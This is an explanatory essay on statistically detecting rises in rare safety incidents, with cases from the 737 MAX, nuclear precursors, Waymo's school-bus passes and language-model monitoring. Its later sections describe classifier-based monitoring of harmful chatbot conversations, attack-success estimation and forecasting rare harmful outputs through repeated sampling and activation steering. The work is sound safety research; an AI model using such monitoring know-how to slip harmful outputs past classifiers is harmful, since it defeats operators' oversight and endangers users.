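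The MAX's clean record in the United States was too short to show that the plane was safe. Just after the second crash, AirInsight tried to reassure nervous flyers by pointing out that the MAX had made 19,017 US departures from January to November 2018 without an event. By the rule of three, that record could not exclude a crash rate as high as one in 6,300 flights. If the true rate were two crashes per million flights, there would be a 96% chance of seeing no crashes in that many departures.

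#### What the first investigation showed

Investigators learned much more from the wreckage and recordings of the first crash than anyone could have from the count. According to the House committee's 2019 briefing, the preliminary accident report showed a 20-degree difference between the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes a later written answer from the FAA's head. He wrote that after the first crash, the agency knew a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down in response to a nonexistent danger. On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to recover. It had already decided that MCAS needed a design change.

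On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that without that software change, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The House committee gave that lifetime as 30 years, and Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gave it as about 45. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

That decision looks less reckless when the estimate is applied to the small fleet of the time. If the risk is spread evenly over each aircraft's life, the estimate implies only about a 1% chance of another crash in the period between the two accidents. But the FAA staff had assumed that just one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false activation of MCAS. If half of all crews failed, the same calculation gives a chance of 33% to 45%.

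A simulator test in 2012 had already given reason to doubt the assumption. FAA guidance was that pilots would recognise and react to this kind of malfunction within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot took more than ten and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA. The comparison is not exact, because the test pilot had not had the reminder that the FAA later issued, but that reminder did not mention MCAS.

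The FAA's view of the risk changed abruptly after the second crash. NBC San Diego reported that an FAA engineer's preliminary estimate put the risk at more than 13 times what the agency's guidelines allowed, with a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. For a fleet of 387 aircraft, that is roughly 40 to 60 times the rate implied by the December estimate. The FAA told FlightGlobal that a further analysis on 12 March supported the decision to ground the fleet the next day. Boeing told the same outlet that its own risk analysis had been consistent with the FAA's conclusions after the first crash. That agreement would be little reassurance if both analyses assumed that almost every crew would cope.

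### When one accident is enough

Koopman and Kane were right that one incident need not invalidate a safety case with a budget of one incident. But a single incident can still refute an assumption if investigators can trace it to a cause the developers had considered practically impossible.

Suppose the developers of a service claim that a certain fault causes one incident every billion hours. An assessor is 90% sure that they are right, and thinks that otherwise the fault causes one incident every ten million hours. After 20 million hours, investigators trace one incident to this fault. The chance of at least one such incident was 2% if the developers were right and 86% if they were wrong, so the assessor's confidence in the claim should fall from 90% to 17%. Yet the total from all causes might be 20 incidents, exactly as expected, so a test of the total would not raise an alarm.

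A single failure can refute a safety claim only when the evidence identifies the cause. An investigator who knows the outcome can easily find a plausible explanation, so it helps if someone can reproduce the failure in a simulator or predict what the recordings from other copies of the system will contain. The claim must also imply that the failure is very unlikely. For example, one late answer does not refute the assumption that 100 answers per million hours will be late.

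If both conditions hold, shared software becomes an advantage, even though it makes fleet hours misleading. Every 737 MAX had MCAS, so what investigators learned from one aircraft applied to all. Five months of safe flights by other aircraft did not remove the fault. Yet in February 2019, according to the House committee, FAA officials described the first crash as a "one-off". That term could have described a rare error by one crew, but it poorly described a known fleet-wide design weakness.

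Investigating one accident is less useful for estimating how often people or machines will fail to contain a known fault. The Lion Air crash showed that a crew could fail to contain the fault, but not whether one crew in 100 would fail or one in two. The US transport department's inspector general later reviewed the FAA's risk assessments and found that the agency lacked quantitative data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, according to a summary by HSToday.

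Testing ten crews in a simulator could have shown whether the FAA's figure, that one crew in 100 fails, was badly wrong. If the figure is right, the chance that two or more of the ten fail is 0.4%. If half of all crews fail, it is 99%. Supporting the figure with 95% confidence would have taken far more crews, about 300 without a failure.

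## Can more frequent events be counted instead of accidents?

An operator can count the violations that sometimes lead to an incident. Violations are more common than incidents, so a rise in them shows up much sooner. But the count tracks risk only while h, the probability that a violation ends in harm, stays the same. Checking in the field whether h has changed takes as much exposure as counting incidents.

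Suppose every incident in the hypothetical service starts with a misread request, and one misreading in 10,000 ends in an incident. At the baseline rate of one incident per million hours, the service misreads 10,000 requests per million hours, or one every 100 hours. The figures in the table come from the formula for a fixed-exposure test, with a 5% false-alarm probability and 80% power.

| Rise in misreadings | Exposure needed, counting incidents | Exposure needed, counting misreadings |
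|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 9 million hours (2¼ years) | 900 hours (2 hours for the whole fleet) |
| 50% | 31 million hours (8 years) | 3,100 hours (7 hours) |
| 20% | 170 million hours (42 years) | 17,000 hours (37 hours) |
| 1% | 62 billion hours (16,000 years) | 6.2 million hours (1½ years) |

In practice the operator should watch for at least a week, because misreadings may be more common at some times than others. With so many events, the test will also detect rises too small to matter, so the threshold should depend on how large a rise the safety case allows.

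### When the probability of harm changes

Suppose the service shows users a confirmation screen for each request, which stops most misreadings before they do damage. The operator then removes the screen to save time, and h rises fivefold.

| Per million hours | With the screen | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreadings | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that end in an incident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
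| Incidents | 1 | 5 |

The misreading count stays level, so a test of it would raise an alarm only by chance. The one-quarter test of the incident count, which raises an alarm at four incidents, has a 73% chance of catching the change. If misreadings also fell by half, the operator would report an improvement even though the incident rate had risen to 2.5 times its baseline.

In a safer system, the incident count is too slow to serve as a backup. At a baseline of one incident per billion hours, detecting the fivefold rise from incidents would take about 275 years.

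Measuring h directly takes as much exposure as measuring the incident rate itself. By the rule of three, the operator needs 30,000 misreadings without an incident to show that h is at most 1 in 10,000. The service takes three million hours to produce that many misreadings, and three million hours without an incident would already show that its incident rate is at most one per million hours. Anyone who counts violations therefore needs another source for h, and the established methods differ mainly in which source they use.

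### Heinrich's fixed ratios

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 similar accidents cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many safety managers concluded that cutting minor accidents would reduce deaths in proportion.

That conclusion fails when accidents have different causes. Suppose a factory has 300 trips and 30 electric shocks, and each trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a major injury, while each shock has a 1 in 30 chance. Halving the trips reduces accidents by 45% but expected major injuries by only 1.5%.

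Field data are also evidence against a fixed ratio of non-fatal to fatal accidents. In *Accidents and fatal accidents*, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that fatal accidents in Finnish construction tended to be more common when non-fatal ones were less common. Barnett and Wang (2000) found that passengers on American airlines with more non-fatal incidents did not have a higher risk of death. Differences in reporting may explain some of this, since a careful company records more of its small mishaps.

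In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The company's injury rates had been improving, and an independent panel led by James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken this for a sign that its processes were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with hazards such as overfilling a tower with flammable liquid.

### Precursor analysis in nuclear power

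Since 1979, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor Program has estimated a separate probability of core damage for each serious malfunction at a reactor, instead of using one ratio for all events. Analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a risk model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safety systems would also have failed. An event counts as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, and the agency put the probability at about 6 in 1,000.

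Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of how many core-damage accidents the period should have produced. A few events make up most of the sum, so the estimate is less precise than it would be if all the precursors were equally serious. Suppose a record has 50 events with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, five with 1 in 1,000 and one with 6 in 1,000. The total is 0.0115 accidents, and the worst event accounts for more than half of it. The estimate from these 56 events is about as precise as one from three equally serious events.

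The sum can also count the same risk twice. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and its backup generator is out of action 1% of the time. The two overlap once in 1,000 years. Scoring each loss of power at 1% gives that rate. But if the analyst also scores each generator outage by the chance of losing power during it, those scores add another one in 1,000 years, doubling the total. The double counting matters less if the agency uses the scores to rank events and look for trends.

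A more basic weakness is that every score depends on the risk model. The FAA's assumption that only one crew in 100 would mishandle a false MCAS activation was a conditional probability of this kind. If such a figure is 50 times too low, every event score that relies on it is also 50 times too low, and examining more events does not correct the error.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Road-safety researchers have tried to estimate h from the near misses themselves. In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) studied vehicles on crossing paths at junctions with traffic lights, measuring the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the other reaching it. A crash corresponds to a gap of zero, so they fitted a curve to the smallest gaps and extended it to zero. Their estimates showed a promising relationship with the junctions' crash records.

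In a common version of the method, the analyst keeps only gaps shorter than a threshold u. Extreme-value theory suggests that, for a low enough threshold, the distribution of these gaps approaches a standard form, which gives

chance that a near miss is a crash = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how far gaps typically fall below the threshold, and ξ describes how quickly gaps become rarer as they get smaller. The table assumes a threshold of one second and a σ of 0.1 seconds.

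| Value of ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 243 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 0 (the limit of the formula) | 1 in 22,000 |
| −0.02 | 1 in 70,000 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so if its true value is zero, the data are consistent with a crash chance anywhere from zero to 1 in 243. With 10,000 near misses, the range narrows to between 1 in 70,000 and 1 in 9,100. That is still wide, but the analyst can estimate it before any crash has happened.

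The extrapolation also assumes that crashes are the most extreme near misses. This seems reasonable for drivers who misjudge a gap. It is much less reasonable for a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian at all. Such a car keeps going instead of braking late and narrowly missing, so its record of small gaps may not indicate its risk of a crash.

### Counting failed barriers

Denney and Pai break h into parts that an operator can observe. In their example, a taxiing aircraft leaves the runway only if several barriers fail in turn, so h is the product of the barriers' failure probabilities, each given that the earlier ones have failed. Counting barrier failures is therefore the natural way to detect the removal of the confirmation screen, or the practical drift that they worry about.

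In the example, detecting the rise in the relaxed barrier's failure rate from 25% to 40% takes about 60 operations if the old rate is known. Detecting the resulting 50% rise in runway departures takes about 1.9 million operations. The example's ten new operations, with four barrier failures, are too few to establish the rise. If the failure rate had not changed, a difference at least this large between the old and new records would occur 30% of the time.

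However, barriers later in the chain are used less often, so they provide less data. If 10,000 threats meet four successive barriers that each fail one time in ten, the last barrier is used only ten times. The operator can make up for this by testing that barrier deliberately. A shared cause of failure, such as ice that affects both steering and brakes, is harder to deal with, because testing each barrier separately will make h look smaller than it is.

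### Leveson's case for testing assumptions directly

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015) that engineers should derive warning signs from the assumptions behind a system's safety. She prefers this to estimating h. An assumption can be wrong from the start or become wrong as people and conditions change, so she recommends that engineers write down each one, decide how to check it and plan what to do if it fails.

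She objected to likelihood estimates partly because people's judgment is biased. People overweight events they can easily recall and look for evidence that supports what they already believe, so they tend to dismiss a hazard as improbable when they have no data. New software and new ways of working have no history to base a better estimate on. She proposed asking about vulnerability instead, meaning whether an assumption could fail in a way that leads to harm.

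For the hypothetical service, this would mean checking the staff rota as well as counting late answers. A planned staffing cut could invalidate the assumption that someone will answer within a minute, and the operator can act before any answer is late. The 737 MAX also supports her argument, because the test pilot's slow response in 2012 was enough to contradict the four-second assumption without a crash rate.

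Leveson's approach works best for assumptions that should always hold. Where the safety case allows some violations, as with the service's late answers, someone still has to estimate h to decide how many to allow. An operator with hundreds of assumptions also has to decide which to check most often, and that probably requires some idea of how likely each is to fail. Her warning seems most persuasive as a reason not to stop monitoring an assumption just because someone has estimated that it is unlikely to fail.

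### Waymo and the school buses

In Austin, Texas, cameras recorded Waymo's self-driving cars violating one safety assumption, that they will stop for school buses, about two dozen times without hurting anyone. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and to stay stopped. The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Staff review the footage before the district's police mail a ticket to the vehicle's owner.

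The Austin school district might not have been able to count the passes without cameras. It searched its footage for Waymo cars only after one drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta in September 2025. A district police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars passing stopped buses.

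The dated counts come from the district, the press and federal investigators.

| Period | Illegal passes in Austin | Waymo's software |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 4 November 2025 | 14 | Faulty release in wide use from mid-September |
| 5 to 17 November | 5 | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet |
| 18 November to 14 January 2026 | 6 | All affected cars have the fix |
| 15 January to early March | 0 | |
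| 25 March | 1 | |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The new software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to get out of the way. In October, at most about six weeks after the release came into wide use, Waymo's engineers noticed that such passes had become more frequent and found the cause. Waymo caught the fault by monitoring the assumption directly, much as Leveson recommends.

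Crash data would have been useless for this. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that American drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year. From 2014 to 2023, other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses, according to a federal statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Together these figures imply very roughly one death per 12 million illegal passes. At that ratio, Waymo's cars would kill one child in about 150,000 years if they kept making 1.5 illegal passes a week, as they did in Austin that autumn.

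So the lack of collisions provides almost no evidence that the passes were harmless, and neither do the favourable crash statistics Waymo cited when it announced the recall (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). Waymo's h could also be quite different from that of human drivers. Its sensors keep scanning for pedestrians during a pass, which should lower h. But one car stopped for a student and then drove on while the student was still in the road, and children were visible in six of the videos described in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

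#### Could anyone have shown that the fix worked?

By mid-January, the camera record could not show whether the fix had worked. The cameras recorded 19 passes in the 13 weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix and six in the eight weeks after. Excluding an assumed three weeks of school holidays, the rate fell from 1.5 to 1.1 a week. If the fix had no effect, there would be a 37% chance of six or fewer of the 25 passes falling in the later period.

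The record did not show that the fix had failed, either. Waymo linked 12 tickets to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 passes apparently had other causes. Even if the fix worked perfectly, those other causes would have led to about three more passes by mid-January. Six occurred, which is nearly three times as likely if the fix did nothing as if it worked perfectly. That is only weak evidence against the fix. Even if the old rate were known exactly, the usual test would have needed about eight school weeks of data to detect a perfect fix, and only about five weeks were available.

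The district had reached a firmer conclusion by 20 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) reports five passes since Waymo's 5 November letter about software updates, and calls the updates "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The district was right about the speed, but all five passes took place by 14 November, when some cars may still have had the old software. A pass on 1 December, reported in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, was better evidence that the updates weren't working as intended, because every affected car had the fix by then.

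In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars, but more illegal passes followed. A test that short can't reveal much about a rare fault, since even 100 encounters without an error would give an upper bound of 3% on the chance of an illegal pass.

The pass on 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Repairing the August fault would not have prevented this pass, but it counts the same as any other in the total.

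By March the evidence of an improvement was much stronger. The Texas Tribune reported 25 tickets since August, matching the number of passes recorded by 14 January. Even at the lower winter rate, the chance of seven weeks without a pass would be about 1 in 3,000. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the seven weeks begin right after a pass, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. The cameras recorded another pass on 25 March (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). The count cannot show whether the improvement came from the November fix, later software or better remote assistance.

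Waymo probably had the data to settle the question much earlier. While it was installing the fix in November, cars with the old and new software were on the road together. Comparing how often each group passed the stopped buses it encountered would have removed most differences in season and traffic, and Waymo's own monitoring also catches passes that lead to no ticket. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, asked for the software version involved in each pass and the number of stopped school buses each car had met in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo has publicly reported only "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country.

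Nobody outside Waymo can check its claim to be better than human drivers around school buses without knowing how many times its cars encounter them. The district's comparison also leaves out the number of encounters. Its police said that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, whereas Waymo kept getting them. But Waymo's tickets come from a whole fleet, which encounters far more buses than any one driver does.

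#### The federal investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025, after a single media report from Atlanta. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency reasoned that other school bus passes were likely, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, more than three weeks after it finished installing the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, began its own inquiry in January 2026 and has not yet determined a probable cause.

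On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later passes. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the passes it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and has not concluded that the fix failed.

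Most of the passes in NHTSA's count came after the fix, which shows that they continued but not that they were as frequent as before. If the count runs into autumn 2026, it covers about 13 school weeks before the fix was complete and more than 30 after. At an unchanged weekly rate, roughly 70% of the passes would fall in the later period. At an unchanged rate per mile, the share would be even higher, because Waymo's weekly mileage doubled in the meantime. Only seven of the 26 passes in Austin's camera record came after the fix, so NHTSA's count probably includes many later passes from other cities or from Waymo's own reports.

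Waymo says it has received no school-bus tickets since March. If that is true and Austin's cameras have kept running, the rate there has clearly fallen, because at the old rate the district would have recorded about 30 passes in the school weeks since then. In places that lack such cameras, passes could continue unticketed, and only Waymo's own records would show them.

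## Does the huge volume of language model use solve the problem?

Heavy use solves only part of the problem. An operator collects exposure in minutes or days that would take the hypothetical service years, but most harmful outputs go unrecognised. Detecting a rise therefore depends on how many conversations people or programs check reliably.

Suppose a chat service has a billion conversations a day, which is plausible for a large provider, since OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users of ChatGPT. Suppose also that the safety case assumes one harmful conversation per million. A fixed-exposure test for a doubling of that rate needs enough conversations to expect nine harmful ones at the assumed rate. That is nine million conversations, which the service has in 13 minutes. Even if the assumed rate were one per billion, the test would take only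 nine days, as long as no fault shared by every copy of the model makes many conversations fail together.

These times assume that someone recognises every harmful conversation. But a user who wanted dangerous instructions and got them is unlikely to report it, and a user whom the chatbot misled may never find out. Harmful conversations that nobody recognises or reports aren't counted. The operator could instead pay people to read randomly chosen conversations, but they would have to read about nine million to run the same test.

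### What an imperfect classifier does to the count

Operators therefore screen conversations with a classifier, a program that flags those likely to be harmful. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones.

| Per million conversations | At the baseline rate | After a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1 | 2 |
| Correct flags | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| False flags | 1,000 | 1,000 |
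| All flags | 1,000.9 | 1,001.8 |

The doubling increases the number of flags by only 0.09%. By the formula for a fixed-exposure test, detecting it from flags alone takes about 7.6 billion conversations. The chat service has that many in just under eight days, but the test works only if the false-flag rate stays constant. If that rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1.0009 in 1,000, perhaps because a news story has people asking about poisons, the flags increase as much as they would if harm doubled, and more conversations would not help the operator tell the two apart.

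If people correctly judge every flag, the false ones drop out. The operator then needs about 10 million conversations and 10,000 reviews, 900 times fewer than by reading conversations at random. A better classifier mainly reduces the number of reviews:

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Conversations needed, flags alone | Conversations needed, every flag reviewed | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
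| 1 in 1,000 | 7.6 billion | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 770 million | 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 87 million | 10 million | 110 |
| 1 in 1 million | 18 million | 10 million | 19 |

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false flags in the first row, every million conversations produce ten false confirmations along with the 0.9 real ones. Detecting a doubling of the incident rate then takes 87 million conversations and 87,000 reviews.

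There may also be too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. High volume helps with the statistics, because an operator who can review only a tenth of the flags can pick that tenth at random and still collect the same 10,000 reviews from 100 million conversations. But the people in the other flagged conversations would get no help.

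#### Correcting the flag rate

An operator can also estimate the harmful rate from flags by using two properties of the classifier. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful conversations that it flags. Then

harmful rate = flag rate × precision / recall

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this correction to estimate how often attackers get a language model to break its safety rules. They had to measure precision and recall again for a second style of attack.

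An operator looking for a rise has to do the same, because precision changes with the rate of harmful conversations. In the example, precision is 0.09% at the baseline rate and almost twice that after the rate doubles. An operator who kept using the old precision would estimate 1.0009 harmful conversations per million instead of two.

Recall is harder to measure because the classifier misses only 0.1 harmful conversations per million, so a reviewer would have to read about ten million unflagged conversations to find one. Yet a fall in recall can completely hide a rise in harm. If a new model words its harmful answers differently and recall falls from 90% to 45%, harm could double without any increase in the number of confirmed cases.

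Reports from people offer a partial check on how much a classifier misses. If users report 20 harmful conversations and the classifier has flagged 18 of them, its recall may be about 90%, unless users mostly notice the same obvious cases that the classifier catches. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

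### OpenAI's estimates of rare conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of rare conversation.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
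| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

At a billion weekly users, 0.15% is 1.5 million people. These figures cover users who may be in trouble, whether or not ChatGPT responded well, so they measure dangerous situations rather than safety incidents.

Random variation is negligible at this scale. A sample of 100 million messages would contain about 10,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, and the standard error would be about 1% of that count. Measurement is the larger problem. OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly, and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. It compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

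One in 10,000 is also the estimated share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania. The classifier in the example would flag 11 messages in 10,000, only about one of them correctly. An operator who reported the raw flag rate would overstate the problem elevenfold. If a later version of the classifier made half as many false flags, the reported rate would fall by almost half with no change in users. The operator can avoid such a break in the series by running both versions on the same conversations for a while.

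OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen because models tend to fail on them. The table compares the October 2025 update of GPT-5 with the August version, both on these tests and in OpenAI's estimates for real traffic. The first column is derived from OpenAI's published compliance scores.

| Subject | Fall in poor responses, difficult tests | Estimated fall in poor responses, real traffic |
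|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | About 80% |

The tests got the direction right each time, but no single factor would have converted their results into real-world rates. Even the definition of a poor response is uncertain, since clinicians who rated responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a May update, gave no new prevalence figures. It described requests that look harmless on their own and become worrying only in light of earlier messages or conversations. A classifier that reads one message at a time would miss them.

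### Messages, conversations, users or tasks?

Whether the rate of an incident has risen can depend on the unit of exposure. Suppose conversations average ten messages and one message in ten million leads to harm, which is one harmful conversation per million. If users start having conversations twice as long and the model has not become worse, the rate per conversation doubles while the rate per message stays the same.

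The effect can be larger for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing damage, a task with 100 calls has a 1% chance and a task with 500 has a 4.9% chance. An operator's incidents per task will therefore rise as its customers assign longer tasks, even if the risk per call stays the same.

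Rates per user measure how many people are at risk. They can hide a rise among a few heavy users, because someone with 50 harmful conversations in a week counts once. Rates per message can be inflated by a single persistent user who produces a cluster of events.

The best unit seems to be the one the safety case uses to state its claim. The operator should also log the other units, because a change in conversation length or task length can explain a rise in one rate but not another.

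Analysts also need a rule for counting incidents, the numerator of the rate. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures of one model count as one incident or many. If a faulty update makes a model give 10,000 users the same dangerous advice, an analyst studying causes might count one incident, while one studying harm would count 10,000. Either rule can work in a test for a rise, as long as the baseline uses the same rule and the test accounts for clusters of related incidents.

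### Incident databases without denominators

Outside the companies, most evidence comes from public databases of AI incidents, which volunteers and researchers compile largely from news reports. The AI Incident Database had 1,200 incidents by October 2025. But a count from such a database combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = incident rate × exposure × share of incidents recorded

If the number of recorded chatbot incidents doubles in a year, chatbots may have become more dangerous, people may have used them twice as much, or journalists may have covered them more. Nobody can tell which without knowing how much people used chatbots and what share of incidents was recorded.

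*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a database reflects events. It used self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles driven. Month by month, the database's 75 self-driving incidents barely correlated with the mandatory reports (0.12), and allowing for publication delays did not strengthen the correlation much. The paper also used each source to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance.

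The comparison probably makes the database look somewhat worse than it is. The database includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which the California reports do not cover. It also had at most four incidents a month, so chance alone would keep the correlation low. Still, having so few incidents and such uneven coverage makes it a poor basis for detecting a rise.

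Accounting for miles driven also changed the apparent trend. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data do not establish that the cars became safer. Still, an analyst who had only the count could miss a real improvement of this kind.

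No one records exposure for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of "stars" that users of the software site GitHub had given to eight popular deepfake tools. After this adjustment and another for media attention, the signal rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The researchers treat the adjusted figures as a measure of reporting relative to the availability of tools. That caution seems right, because people can star a tool without using it, and one fraudster can use a tool thousands of times.

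A provider could supply the missing denominator for chatbots by publishing its monthly number of conversations. To make the rates comparable, it would also need to publish its definition of an incident, because definitions differ. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, for example, while the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development covers only actual harm.

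### Forecasting rare behaviour before anyone sees it

Developers can sometimes estimate the rate of a rare behaviour before it has occurred in use. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that is refused once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. A single refusal does not show whether the chance of a harmful answer is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

#### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

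In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each test query, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger number of queries. Let p be the probability of a harmful answer that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. The table uses invented numbers, and its last two rows are forecasts from the first two.

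| Number of queries | Probability of harm for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no harmful output. But the forecast implies that 100,000 queries sent after release will include one that produces harm about once in every 60 times it is repeated.

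Jones and colleagues tested the method on versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They report useful forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude.

In a harder test, forecasting the probability of the single riskiest query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

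Two things limit how well these results apply to a real release. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a stand-in for useful instructions. The method also assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution, but real attackers adapt to refusals, which the test attackers did not do.

#### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

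Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to measure the probability for each query. They "steered" the model towards harmful answers by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, then corrected for the steering. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the steered model

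For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the steered model gives it half the time. Each occurrence then has a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the steered model will contain the answer, so the estimated rate is 250 × 1/5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the chance of seeing the answer even once would be only about 5%.

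The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is weak for the rarest answers because the direct estimates used 10,000 samples per query, and a 1-in-10,000 answer has a 37% chance of not appearing in that many.

Angell and colleagues also asked each of five small open models 313 harmful questions, repeating every question 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

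An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so the classifier problem applies here too. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of questions would appear to get a harmful answer even from a safe model. The 18% for Olmo suggests that the judge is much more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. But reweighting cannot remove such errors, because it estimates how often the judge would call an answer harmful, including when the judge is wrong.

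Small changes in a question's wording, made with no attempt to trick the model, could also change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore little help in predicting the risk from the next user's question.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used related techniques from statistical physics on a small model that writes children's stories. They suggested extrapolating from precise estimates for a few queries, using a method like that of Jones and colleagues.

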